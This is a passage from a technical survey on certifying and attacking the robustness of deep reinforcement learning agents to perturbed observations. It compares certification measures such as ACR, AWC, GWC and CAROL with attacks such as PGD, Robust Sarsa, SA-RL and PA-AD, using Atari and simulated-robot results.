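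Such a harsh bound can be accurate, as a simple game shows. An agent earns 1 point per step forever, for a discounted total of 100. If an attacker changes its first action, the agent falls into a trap and loses 1 point per step forever, for a total of −100. The loss is 200, slightly more than the published bound of 198. The published constant is about 1% too small because the proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one of its two terms. The corrected constant, 2R_max/(1 − γ)², is 20,000 times R_max when γ = 0.99 and gives a bound of exactly 200. The correction hardly affects the other figures here. Since the corrected bound is exact for this game, no tighter bound can hold for every environment. A tighter bound has to use knowledge of the particular environment, such as how easily an agent can recover from a mistake.

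### One step in a thousand

One example is a game that lasts 1,000 steps and begins at a fork. The left path leads to a corridor that gives 1 point on each of the remaining 999 steps. The right path leads to an empty room that gives no points and has no exit. Without an attack, two agents each go left and earn 999 points.

All of the first agent's actions in the corridor have certificates, so its ACR is 99.9%. But an attacker can make it go right at the fork, which leaves it with zero reward.

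The second agent has a certificate only at the fork. In the corridor, either of two buttons moves the agent forward, and an attacker can make it switch between them at any time. Its ACR is 0.1%, and its reward under attack is 999.

Oikarinen and colleagues make the same objection to the ACR. They accept that reward is less likely to change when most actions stay the same, but warn that one early change can put an agent on an entirely different path. A high ACR therefore may not mean a high reward. In the example, the clean recording contains no certificates for the empty room, where the first agent ends up.

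Finding the worst outcome requires trying every action that remains possible at each uncertified step. With n such steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ paths (Zhang and colleagues print this as nᵐ). Twenty steps with three possible actions each give about 3.5 billion paths. A new path may also pass through further uncertified states.

### Small losses that add up

The ACR gives every step the same weight, although some actions matter far more than others. In Freeway, if the chicken is 100 steps from completing a crossing, that crossing adds about 0.366 to the Q-value of going up, ignoring any later crossings. Waiting for one step delays the crossing by one step and multiplies its value by 0.99, a reduction of about 0.0037.

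The two Q-values differ by only 1%, so their certified limits can easily overlap, and the step may well fail certification. Certification is generally hardest where the agent rates two actions almost equally. If its ratings are accurate, switching between those actions at a single step loses little reward, so a low ACR can make the agent look more fragile than it is.

An attacker can repeat the change, however. If it makes the chicken wait at every step, the chicken never crosses and the whole 0.366 is lost. The gap between two Q-values is only the price of one changed action followed by normal play. Under a continued attack, the total loss is the discounted sum of these gaps along the path the agent actually takes, provided the Q-values are accurate. In this case it is

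0.00366 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.00366 × 100 = 0.366

Weighting each step of the ACR by its Q-value gap would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the weights would come from the clean recording, while the loss depends on the gaps along the attacked path.

### A stable action can be a bad one

A certificate guarantees that an action stays the same, whether the action is good or bad. We can therefore infer little about reward from stability, as the three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows.

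The environment has three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state. Action 2 moves it to the next state, or from S₃ back to S₁. The agent earns 1 point for leaving S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. This description matches the paper's text and reported values but contradicts its printed list of transitions. The attacker can present any state as any other.

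The best clean policy leaves S₁ and then stays in S₂ forever. The attacker defeats this policy by showing the agent S₂ whenever the agent is really in S₁, so the agent stays in S₁ and earns nothing. If the agent starts in S₂ or S₃, the attacker shows it S₁, which makes it move on without earning any reward until it reaches S₁ and gets stuck.

With γ = 0.99, four policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Can an attacker change its behaviour? | Clean value from S₁, S₂, S₃ | Value under attack |
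|---|---|---|---|
| Best clean policy | yes, in every state | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | no | 0, 100, 100 | unchanged |
| Always move on | no | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | unchanged |
| Choose at random | no | 50, 50, 50 | unchanged |

A policy that always stays would have an ACR of 100%, while the best clean policy would have an ACR of zero. If the game starts in S₁, both earn nothing under attack. If it starts in S₂, always staying earns the full 100 under any attack. A policy that always moves on is equally stable, but it earns a point only every third step, when it leaves S₁.

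The random policy's actions vary even without an attacker, so a strict ACR does not apply to it. But its action probabilities never change, so the total variation distance is zero and the theorem correctly gives a loss of zero. The six remaining deterministic policies, including the one with the highest reward without an attack, stay in some states and move on in others. The attacker can therefore trigger either action, and the reward of all six falls to zero.

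Judging an agent's reward therefore requires both its ACR and its clean reward. Training for stability can produce agents that act consistently under attack but play poorly. A changed action can also increase the reward. Oikarinen and colleagues found that some agents scored slightly higher under attack than without it, and they point out that the original path may not have been the best one.

### A failed certificate can be harmless

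The attack-trained version of SA-DQN has an ACR of zero, but it won every game of Pong by 21 points under the attack that Zhang and colleagues tried. Its ACR may therefore reflect loose bounds rather than vulnerability to attack.

In other cases the attacker really can change the action, but the alternative is just as good, like the second button in the corridor. RADIAL-DQN's training penalty allows for such swaps, but the ACR does not.

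The effect of a change may also disappear. If an attacker moves the paddle in Pong the wrong way but the agent brings it back before the ball arrives, the game can return to exactly the state it would have reached without the attack. From then on, any certificates from the clean recording apply again. Whether this happens depends on the game and can't be determined from the network's output limits.

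### When every action changes a little

For a simulated robot, the step-by-step argument fails at the first step. An attack can nearly always alter a motor command slightly, so the robot's next position differs a little from the clean one. From then on, the robot is in states outside the recording, so the certified limits on its commands no longer apply exactly.

How far it strays depends on the physics. Suppose an attack can add at most 0.01 units of displacement per step, and any existing displacement is multiplied by a factor λ at each step. If λ = 0.9, the robot tends to correct itself, and the displacement can never exceed 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 units. If λ = 1.1, errors grow, and after 50 steps the displacement can reach

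0.01 × (1.1⁵⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 11.6 units

The limit on each step's disturbance is the same in both cases. Turning it into a guarantee about reward requires a reliable value for λ, which may vary from state to state, and a limit on how much reward the robot loses for a given displacement. A hopping robot may lose almost no reward from small displacements until one tips it over. In Hopper, for example, SA-DDPG's commands stay within a band that averages about 1% of their range, but the agent still lost more than half its reward under the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues consider these guarantees hard to obtain for all but the simplest tasks, such as balancing an inverted pendulum.

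## What does reward under attack measure, and what can it miss?

Reward under attack is the total reward an agent earns while an attacker alters its observations. It measures performance directly, and it works for games and robots too complex for a proof about reward. But a stronger attack could lower it further, so it is only an upper limit on the worst-case reward.

Experimenters measure reward under attack by running an attack at every step of an episode, adding up the reward, and averaging the totals over several episodes.

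### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on agents with discrete actions is projected gradient descent (PGD), which comes from image classification. The attacker needs access to the network and picks a number L to increase, usually one that grows as other actions catch up with the agent's chosen action. The gradient of L shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase it. PGD then repeats one update:

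ŝ ← clip(ŝ + η × sign of the gradient of L at ŝ)

Here η is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the edge of its permitted range. If η is a quarter of ε, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four rounds.

In the untargeted form, any change of action counts as a success, regardless of its effect on the reward. Suppose an agent rates three actions at 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. It is usually easiest to make the agent switch to the second action, which barely lowers the reward if the ratings are accurate. An attacker who wants to reduce the reward would try to make it choose the third.

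Running PGD for longer does not rule out a stronger attack. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rounds from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari agents, and the scores did not fall further. This suggests that 10 rounds were enough for that search, but an attack with a different objective might still have succeeded.

### Reward that rises under attack

An attacker trying to minimise reward can always leave the observations unchanged, so a well-directed attack should never help the agent, but untargeted PGD sometimes does. Oikarinen and colleagues found that RADIAL-DQN's average score in Freeway was 33.2 without an attack, 33.35 at a budget of 1/255 and 33.4 at 3/255. It fell to 29.1 only at 5/255.

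The same pattern appeared in CoinRun and Jumper, two games that generate new levels automatically. On the training levels, RADIAL-PPO's score at 5/255 rose from 7.12 to 7.34 in CoinRun and from 6.59 to 6.83 in Jumper.

These increases are small, each about one standard error of the difference, so chance could explain them. Oikarinen and colleagues nevertheless take them as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak test of an agent's reward.

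Reward increased more in Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues' standard PPO agent earned 5,271 on average without an attack and 5,648 when they added random noise to its readings. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The standard deviation between episodes also fell, from 1,074 to 87, so a few bad episodes probably pulled down the average without an attack.

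### Attacks on simulated robots

An attacker targeting a robot with continuous motor commands needs a way to decide which changes to a command are harmful. Zhang and colleagues compared several approaches.

The critic attack uses a critic, a network that some training methods produce alongside the agent to estimate future reward. The attack looks for the false observation that triggers the action with the lowest estimate, so it fails if the critic is inaccurate. PPO's critic is also unsuitable because it rates states instead of actions. A false observation with a low rating describes a bad state, but the action it triggers may be good in the robot's true state.

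The maximal-action-difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It searches for the observation that moves the agent's action as far as possible from the original, whether or not the new action is worse. The difference is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero and the search needs random noise to get started.

Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the finished agent. It records the agent's play and fits a function Q so that Q(s, a) is close to r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A second term penalises Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly. Without this term, the gradients used in the attack could reflect errors in the critic instead of real differences in reward. The attack then searches for the observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value.

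The table shows average rewards over 50 episodes. SA-PPO here is the version that Zhang and colleagues trained with bound propagation.

| Attack | Standard PPO, Humanoid | SA-PPO, Humanoid | SA-PPO, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,271 | 6,401 | 3,704 |
| Critic | 5,495 | 6,398 | 3,698 |
| Random noise | 5,648 | 6,208 | 3,709 |
| MAD | 1,140 | 6,380 | 3,443 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,036 | 4,707 | 1,236 |
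| Robust Sarsa and MAD combined | 884 | 4,690 | 1,224 |

Standard PPO would look completely robust in Humanoid if it were tested only with the critic attack and random noise. In Hopper, the MAD attack reduces SA-PPO's reward by 7%, while the combined attack reduces it by 67%.

The choice of attack can also change which agent looks better. In Walker2d, a simulated pair of legs, standard PPO gets a reward of 4,469 under the MAD attack and SA-PPO gets 4,343, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, standard PPO gets 914 and SA-PPO gets 2,168.

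### Finding the best attacker

These attacks all choose each false observation separately, but their effects "compound along trajectories" (*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so a good attacker has to plan. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best attacker against a fixed policy is a reinforcement learning problem (Lemma 1).

The attacker takes the place of the agent, and the original agent becomes part of the environment. The attacker sees the true state s, and its "action" is the false observation ŝ that it shows. Whenever the agent earns a reward r, the attacker earns −r. A large penalty rules out observations beyond the budget. The chance of moving to state s′ is

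p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a)

The agent chooses action a with the probability it assigns to a when it sees ŝ, and the environment responds to that action from the true state s.

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so under standard conditions a best attacker exists, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. The lemma assumes that the agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation. The agent's reward under the best attacker satisfies

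V(s) = the minimum, over permitted observations ŝ, of the expected value of r + γV(s′)

Applying this formula repeatedly to any initial guess for V converges to the exact answer, because each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

Suppose an attacker can make a robot either stumble or step towards a ledge. If it stumbles, it loses 2 points and then recovers. If it steps towards the ledge, it loses nothing as long as it then sees correctly and walks back, but a second false observation would send it over the edge and lose it 10 points. A Q-value learned from clean play gives the step a loss of 0, so an attacker using it chooses the stumble. The formula above assumes that the attack continues, so it gives the step a loss of 10γ, or 9.9 points with γ = 0.99, and an attacker using it chooses the step.

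An exact solution is possible only when there are few states. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a small grid. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. Its policy comes from an exact table of values rather than a neural network. An attacker who can shift the agent's apparent position by one square makes it enter a trap repeatedly, and its total score falls without limit.

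### Attackers that learn

For larger tasks, the same paper uses a second neural network as the attacker, trained by trial and error without access to the agent's network. The attacker receives the true state and outputs a change to each sensor reading, which is clipped to the budget. The researchers call this the "optimal" attack, with quotation marks because a trained network may not find the true optimum. Later papers call it SA-RL.

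Attacker training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so they trained 100 to 200 attackers against each agent and reported the lowest reward. For Robust Sarsa, they used the best of 30 critics.

| Task | Agent | Clean reward | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
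| Walker2d | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Robust Sarsa nearly stops the standard agents in Ant and HalfCheetah. The learned attacker makes them run backwards, which produces the negative scores.

Results for the same method can differ between papers. In 2020, the combined attack had reduced SA-PPO's reward in Walker2d to 2,076, well below its reward of 2,908 under the learned attacker. Both papers report a clean reward of 4,487, but their averages under random noise differ by almost 400 points, so the results probably come from different trained networks.

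Even on the same network, the learned attacker was not always the strongest attack. Against one robustly trained Walker2d agent with memory, it reduced the reward to 3,663, while Robust Sarsa reduced it to 3,239. The learned attacker, though called "optimal", therefore probably missed the optimum by at least 400 points.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues introduced PA-AD, an attack with a smaller learning problem than SA-RL, in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021). A "director" learns which way to push the agent's action, and an "actor" computes, without learning, an observation that pushes it that way. In Ant, the director chooses a direction for 8 motor commands, whereas an SA-RL attacker chooses changes to 111 sensor readings.

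PA-AD reduced a standard PPO agent's reward to 171 in Hopper and 813 in Walker2d, compared with 636 and 1,048 under the strongest earlier attacks. The Hopper agent's clean reward was 3,104, close to that of the agents in the two earlier papers. With the same budget of 0.075, the lowest known reward for standard PPO in Hopper fell from 733 to 636 to 171 as attacks improved.

This progress may not carry over to agents that see images. *SEBA* (2025) reports that PA-AD and SA-RL are the strongest attacks against agents that receive a short list of sensor readings, but are much weaker against agents that receive camera images. Each also took about 4 million interactions to train. A high reward under a learned attacker is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an agent that sees images.

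### No single strongest attack

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares eight attacks on the same agents in Ant. The table compares a standard agent trained with SAC, another common training method, with an agent trained with VALT, the paper's own robust method. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes.

| Attack | Standard SAC | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
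| None | 6,583 | 6,719 |
| Random noise | 996 | 6,552 |
| MAD | −27 | 5,287 |
| PGD on the critic's Q-value | −23 | 2,757 |
| Robust Sarsa | −106 | 3,088 |
| SA-RL, attacker trained with SAC | −1,953 | 3,808 |
| SA-RL, attacker trained with PPO | −725 | 4,281 |
| PA-AD, attacker trained with SAC | −1,047 | 5,152 |
| PA-AD, attacker trained with PPO | −7 | 3,684 |

The strongest attack on the standard agent is SA-RL with SAC. The robust agent, however, earns over 1,000 more points of reward under that attack than under PGD, which requires no trained attacker. Training the PA-AD attacker with PPO instead of SAC makes it weaker against the standard agent but stronger against the robust one.

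Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran a much larger search in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They tested eight robust training methods in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which gave 24 agents. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust Sarsa. They tested each attacker over 1,000 episodes. Attacking one agent took about 1,382 CPU-hours.

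Some agents that performed well without an attack earned little or no reward under one. One in HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 to −89, and one in Walker2d fell from 6,129 to 401. The best agent in Hopper kept 1,487 of its 2,617 points.

Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, was the strongest against 13 of the 24 agents, SA-RL against 8 and PA-AD against 3. Many margins were tiny, but others were large. One Walker2d agent still earned 2,667 points under Robust Sarsa but only 1,603 under PA-AD. Robust Sarsa's lead is even more surprising because Andam and colleagues had already used it to screen out weak agents.

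Large searches for attacks also suggest that some earlier tests overstated robustness. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL-PPO in Hopper with only the MAD attack, and it still earned a reward of 3,252. Andam and colleagues trained their own agent with the RADIAL method and reduced its reward to 859 at the same budget. The two agents were trained separately, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

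### Upper and lower limits

The worst-case reward is the minimum over all attackers within the budget, so no single attacker can push the expected reward below it. A certified reward bound is a number that the expected reward provably cannot fall below. Together they give

certified reward bound ≤ worst-case reward ≤ reward under any attack

Clean reward is also an upper limit on worst-case reward, because an attacker is allowed to do nothing. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under attack at 3/255, so the attacked score doesn't lower that limit.

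The worst-case reward lies between an upper limit found by an attack and a lower limit established by a proof. Better attacks and proofs narrow this range. If every action in a deterministic game has a certificate, both limits equal the clean reward. For SA-PPO in Hopper, the learned attacker gives an upper limit of about 1,076, but the total-variation theorem is too loose to give a useful lower limit. The worst-case reward could therefore be anywhere from the lowest possible score up to that figure.

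The gap can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A keeps 3,000 points under the strongest known attack and agent B keeps 2,000. A's worst-case reward could still be 500 and B's 1,900. Proving that A is more robust requires a certified lower bound on A's reward that is higher than B's reward under some attack.

Both limits must also describe the same quantity. Theorems often bound discounted reward, while experimenters usually report undiscounted scores. Andam and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. The true average can be higher or lower than the interquartile mean, so the interquartile mean is not strictly an upper limit on the worst-case expected reward.

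A measured average also has sampling error, so choosing the lowest of many averages makes the result too low. SA-PPO's score of 1,076 in Hopper has a standard deviation of 791 over 50 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 112. If 200 equally strong attackers each had a standard error of that size, the lowest of their averages would typically be about 300 points below the true value. Running the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes removes this bias.

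## Can the worst-case reward be searched for directly?

For a problem with only a few states, a short algorithm finds the worst-case reward exactly. For an Atari game, searching through every action an attacker might cause gives a proven lower limit on the reward, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the game. Faster methods follow a single path, look only one step ahead or merge all the paths into one range, but each loses accuracy or part of the guarantee.

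### An exact answer for small problems

Zhang and colleagues turn their formula for the best attacker into an algorithm. It stores a value V(s) for each state, starting from zero, and then does the following for every state in turn:

1. For each observation the attacker may show, it finds the agent's action and adds the immediate reward to γ times the stored value of the next state. If chance plays a part, it averages over the possible actions and next states.
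2. It stores the lowest of these results as the new V(s).

The algorithm repeats the whole sweep until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold.

We can try this on the three-state example with a weaker attacker, which can only disguise S₁ as S₂ and S₂ as S₁. The agent follows the best clean policy, so it leaves S₁ and stays in S₂ or S₃. With γ = 0.99, the stored values are:

| Sweep | V(S₁) | V(S₂) | V(S₃) |
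|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| Limit | 0 | 99 | 100 |

In S₃ the agent always sees the true state and earns a point at every step. In S₂ the attacker can make it lose one point by moving to S₃. In S₁ the attacker can keep it in place forever without any reward. The values take about 460 sweeps to come within one point of their limits, but each sweep checks only five observations.

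For Atari images, even a budget of one brightness step would require checking 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ observations for every state. The algorithm also needs the probability of every possible next state, but a game emulator produces only one next state at a time.

Most of this work is redundant, however, because the attacker can influence the game only through the agent's action. In Freeway, all those images lead to at most three different actions. It would be enough to know which actions the attacker can cause in each state and find the minimum reward over those. Finding the exact list of actions is still too hard in general (Oikarinen and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard), but bound propagation gives a list that includes every action the attacker can cause and possibly some that it can't.

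### Following every possible path

The Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC), which Oikarinen and colleagues define, is the lowest total reward over all the paths that such lists allow. The search works as follows:

1. At the current frame, compute a certified lower and upper limit for the Q-value of each action.
2. Cross off every action whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit.
3. If one action remains, take it. If several remain, save the game and try each of them in turn, returning to step 1 after each one.
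4. At the end of each path, record the total reward, and keep the lowest total found so far.

Suppose the limits in one frame of Freeway are 4.6 to 5.4 for going up, 4.1 to 4.9 for staying put and 0.5 to 1.5 for going down. Going down can never reach 4.6, the highest lower limit, so the agent will not choose it on any permitted image. Staying put could reach 4.9, so the search has to try both staying put and going up.

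Staying put may be on the list only because the limits are loose. An extra branch like this can lower the minimum but cannot raise it. The search still includes every episode that a real attacker could produce, so AWC cannot be higher than the worst-case reward.

This argument requires both the environment and the policy to be deterministic. Suppose an action earns 10 points or nothing with equal probability. Its expected reward is 5, but a search that tries it once may record 10, which is too high for a lower limit. A random policy causes a different problem. Suppose an agent goes left with probability about 0.7 and right with probability about 0.3. If the limits on these probabilities do not overlap, step 2 crosses off going right, even though the agent would still go right about 30% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues also test agents trained with PPO and A3C, which choose actions at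 random during training, but make them always take the most probable action during the tests.

In Atari experiments, fixing the random seed at the start of an episode removes the game's randomness. AWC is then a lower bound on the reward for that seed. The search allows for an attacker that foresees every random event in the game, and a real attacker can do no better, so the average AWC over many seeds is also a lower bound on the expected reward, apart from sampling error.

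The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of uncertified steps, so the amount of computation depends heavily on the action certification rate (ACR). In a 1,000-step game with two possible actions at each uncertified step, an ACR of 98% on every path leaves about a million paths, while 90% leaves about 10³⁰. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared AWC with faster measures, they used only the first 80 steps of Freeway.

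### Following one greedy path

The Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) avoids this growth by following a single action at each step instead of branching. From the same list of possible actions, it picks the one with the lowest Q-value on the unaltered frame, or the least probable one if the agent outputs probabilities. Each step then needs only one round of bound propagation, so computation grows linearly with the episode's length.

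The greedy path is one of the paths that AWC compares, so GWC is never lower than AWC for the same deterministic game. It can be higher, as a two-step game shows. At the first step, the agent prefers action A, but its certified limits also allow B. After A, it prefers C, but the limits also allow D. After B, only E is possible.

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C (no attack) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
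| A, then D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B, then E | 3 | 5 | 8 |

If the agent's Q-values are accurate and there is no discounting, it rates A at 10 and B at 8. GWC therefore takes B and ends with 8 points. AWC tries all three paths and finds the lowest total, which is 2. GWC misses this total even with accurate Q-values, because A's value of 10 assumes that nobody interferes at the second step.

Whether 8 is too high or too low depends on which actions an attacker can really cause:

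| Changes an attacker can really cause | True worst case | AWC | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both B and D | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Only B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 2 | 8 |

AWC is never above the true worst case. GWC is above it in the first row, equal to it in the second and below it in the third, so GWC is an estimate and not a certificate. GWC also isn't an upper limit like reward under attack, because it may follow a path that no attacker can produce.

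Two results from Oikarinen and colleagues, both at a budget of 1/255, show how hard a GWC score can be to interpret. In Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN has a GWC of 45,770, which is higher than its clean reward of 44,495. The worst-case reward cannot exceed the clean reward, although the difference here is small enough to be due to chance. In Pong, a standard A3C agent won every game by 21 points under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, but its GWC is −21, the lowest possible score. We cannot tell from these two scores alone whether the attack missed a serious weakness or the certified limits allowed actions that no image can trigger.

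### Letting the search grow with the budget

Wu and colleagues also search a tree of possible paths, but they use a smoothed policy and start with a budget of zero. (They bound reward in other ways by adding noise throughout an episode.) Their search relies on an extension of the certified radius. If p₁ is the rescaled smoothed Q-value of the best action and pₖ₊₁ that of the action ranked k + 1, then

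rₖ = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(pₖ₊₁)]

and for any budget below rₖ, the policy's action must be one of the top k.

In the earlier example, the smoothed values of the best two actions were 5.0 and 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, σ was 0.1, and the radius was about 0.010. If a third action has a value of 2.0, its radius is 0.05 × 0.84, or about 0.042. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 may therefore be able to make the agent take the second action but not the third, so the search can ignore the third.

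At a budget of zero, the tree contains only the clean path. At each state on that path, the search adds the alternative actions to a queue ordered by radius, the budget at which each action becomes possible. It then takes the first action in the queue, raises the budget to that action's radius and explores the new branch to its end, adding the alternatives at each new state to the queue. The tree cannot change between one radius and the next, so the search does not have to test the budgets in between.

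If action B in the two-step game had a radius of 0.010 and D had one of 0.030, the search would produce this list:

| Budget | Lower limit on reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.010 | 10 |
| 0.010 to 0.030 | 8 |
| 0.030 and above | 2 |

One search thus covers a range of budgets, while AWC needs a new search for each budget. Wu and colleagues again measure the budget by the overall length of the change to the image.

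Wu and colleagues also reduce the work of searching in two ways. If a game has no negative rewards, the search can abandon a path as soon as its running total reaches the lowest total already found, because the running total can't fall. This works in Freeway but not in Pong, where the agent can lose points. The search also skips states it has already explored. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, and they consider it unsuitable for long episodes or large sets of actions.

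The resulting limit applies to the smoothed policy in a deterministic environment, from one starting state. Its statistical confidence also falls as the tree grows. Wu and colleagues calculate it as (1 − α)ᴺ, where α is the accepted error probability at each state and N is the number of explored states at which an attack could change the action. With α = 0.1% and 1,000 such states, the confidence would be 37%.

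Under these conditions, the lower limits can be very precise. Wu and colleagues compared theirs with the reward under a PGD attack and found no gap over a wide range of attack budgets. Where the two are equal, they are the worst-case reward, at the stated confidence level. Some agents with the same reward under attack had very different lower limits, so the search also revealed differences that the attack did not.

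The results varied greatly by game. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN had the highest limits, followed by the two versions of SA-DQN, and more noise gave higher limits at large budgets. In Pong, the search produced useful limits only with little noise and at small budgets.

### Looking one step ahead

Another way to avoid a large tree is to search only one step ahead and use the Q-value to estimate the reward from the rest of the game. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this to choose actions while the agent is running. Their method, CARRL, follows the rule described earlier and takes the action with the highest certified lower limit on its Q-value.

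Suppose a robot estimates the value of turning left at 0.9 and turning right at 0.8. If a pedestrian is slightly closer than they appear, turning left might be worth only 0.1, while turning right is worth at least 0.7. A standard DQN turns left because it compares the original estimates, while CARRL turns right because it compares the worst cases. An operator can set a different error range for each sensor reading, and so can allow for errors in the pedestrian's position but none in the robot's own goal.

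Lütjens and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which the agent chooses among 11 headings, earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision. The robustness setting is the size of the range of states that CARRL allows for. With larger settings, the agent had fewer collisions under attack. Its reward also rose at first, but dropped sharply above a setting of about 0.1, where the agent "runs away" from the pedestrian and never reaches its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think the range had come to include states unlike those in training, where the Q-values were inaccurate. They add that even with perfect Q-values, an agent might flee or freeze if every action could lead to a collision.

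In a second test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 time steps. Random noise reduced a standard DQN's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. The noise could shift each reading by up to 0.25, but CARRL allowed for shifts of only 0.05, so the true state was usually outside the range it covered. The certified limits therefore cannot explain the higher score, but the score is evidence that caution helped in practice.

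Even with a wide enough range, a lower limit on a Q-value does not guarantee that the agent will earn at least that much reward. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has made the Q-values perfect, but perfect Q-values would still not account for later attacks or the cautious actions that CARRL takes in response.

The method also needs fairly tight limits on the Q-values. Wu and colleagues consider it suitable only for agents with few inputs and left it out of their Atari tests.

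### Merging all paths into one range

A simulated robot's commands can take any value in a range, so there is no finite list of actions to try. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a method that keeps one range containing all the possible states at each step. This requires a model of the environment, a neural network that learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.

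At each step, CAROL widens the range of true states by the attacker's budget to get a range of observations. It propagates these bounds through the policy to get a range of commands, then through the model to get ranges for the reward and the next state, which it widens to allow for errors in the model. The sum of the lowest reward from each step is a lower limit on the episode's total reward.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a single number as the state. The state starts at 1, and the agent's action equals the number it observes. The state and action add up to both the reward and the next state, apart from random noise that averages zero. Without an attack, the agent earns 2 and then 4, for a total of 6. An attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5:

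| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Observation and action | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 3 |
| Reward | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The expected total reward is therefore between 4 and 8. The lower limit is exact in this case, because an attacker that lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the expected total to 4.

The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the ranges can become far too wide. Suppose a robot is within 0.1 units of the centre of a track and each command moves it exactly back to the centre, so its next position is 0. Interval arithmetic does not account for the link between position and command, so it returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2, which doubles at every later step. After ten steps, the range extends more than 100 units in each direction. Yang and colleagues use the tighter CROWN method for their final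 certificates but still report that errors accumulate over long periods.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Yang and colleagues assume that random noise in the environment does not depend on the state or the action. They also assume that, for any state and action, the model's error stays below a known limit with probability at least 1 − δ_E. Their theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

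worst-case reward ≥ R̂ − (1/√δ) × √(Var/N) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) × C

Here R̂ is the average of the lower limits from N simulated runs, Var is the variance of those limits, T is the number of steps, and C is a remainder that depends on T.

The second term allows for the small number of runs. With 25 runs and δ = 5%, it is about 0.9 standard deviations. The last term allows for the chance that the model's error exceeds its limit at some step. In the experiments, 1 − δ_E is 0.9, so C is multiplied by 0.65 after 10 steps and by 0.88 after 20. Yang and colleagues report R̂ as the certified score, without either subtraction, so their scores are higher than the limits the theorem guarantees.

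The limit on the model's error is also uncertain. In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues explain that they cannot measure the largest error over all states and actions, so they estimate it from states that random policies visit. A trained robot under attack may reach states where the model is less accurate.

#### Results on simulated robots

CAROL uses the same calculation in training, looking one step ahead and penalising the gap between the ordinary reward and the certified lower limit. Yang and colleagues then computed certificates for longer periods at a budget of 1/255, less than a tenth of the budgets they used in training. CAROL could no longer certify a good reward at 10 steps in Ant or at 20 steps in HalfCheetah. Full episodes of these tasks can last 1,000 steps.

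Over shorter periods, CAROL had better certified scores than MBPO, the standard training method it builds on. To compare it with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which do not learn a model, Yang and colleagues trained five separate models and used them to certify every agent. CAROL again had the best scores. When they repeated the calculation assuming the models were perfect, the scores rose and Walker2d became certifiable over longer periods, but the overall pattern was similar.

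Yang and colleagues also compared the certified limit with the reward under the maximal-action-difference (MAD) attack from the same starting states. The reward stayed above the limit, as it should, but the gap widened with the number of steps. They suggest that the attack may be too weak, or that the errors in the limit build up.

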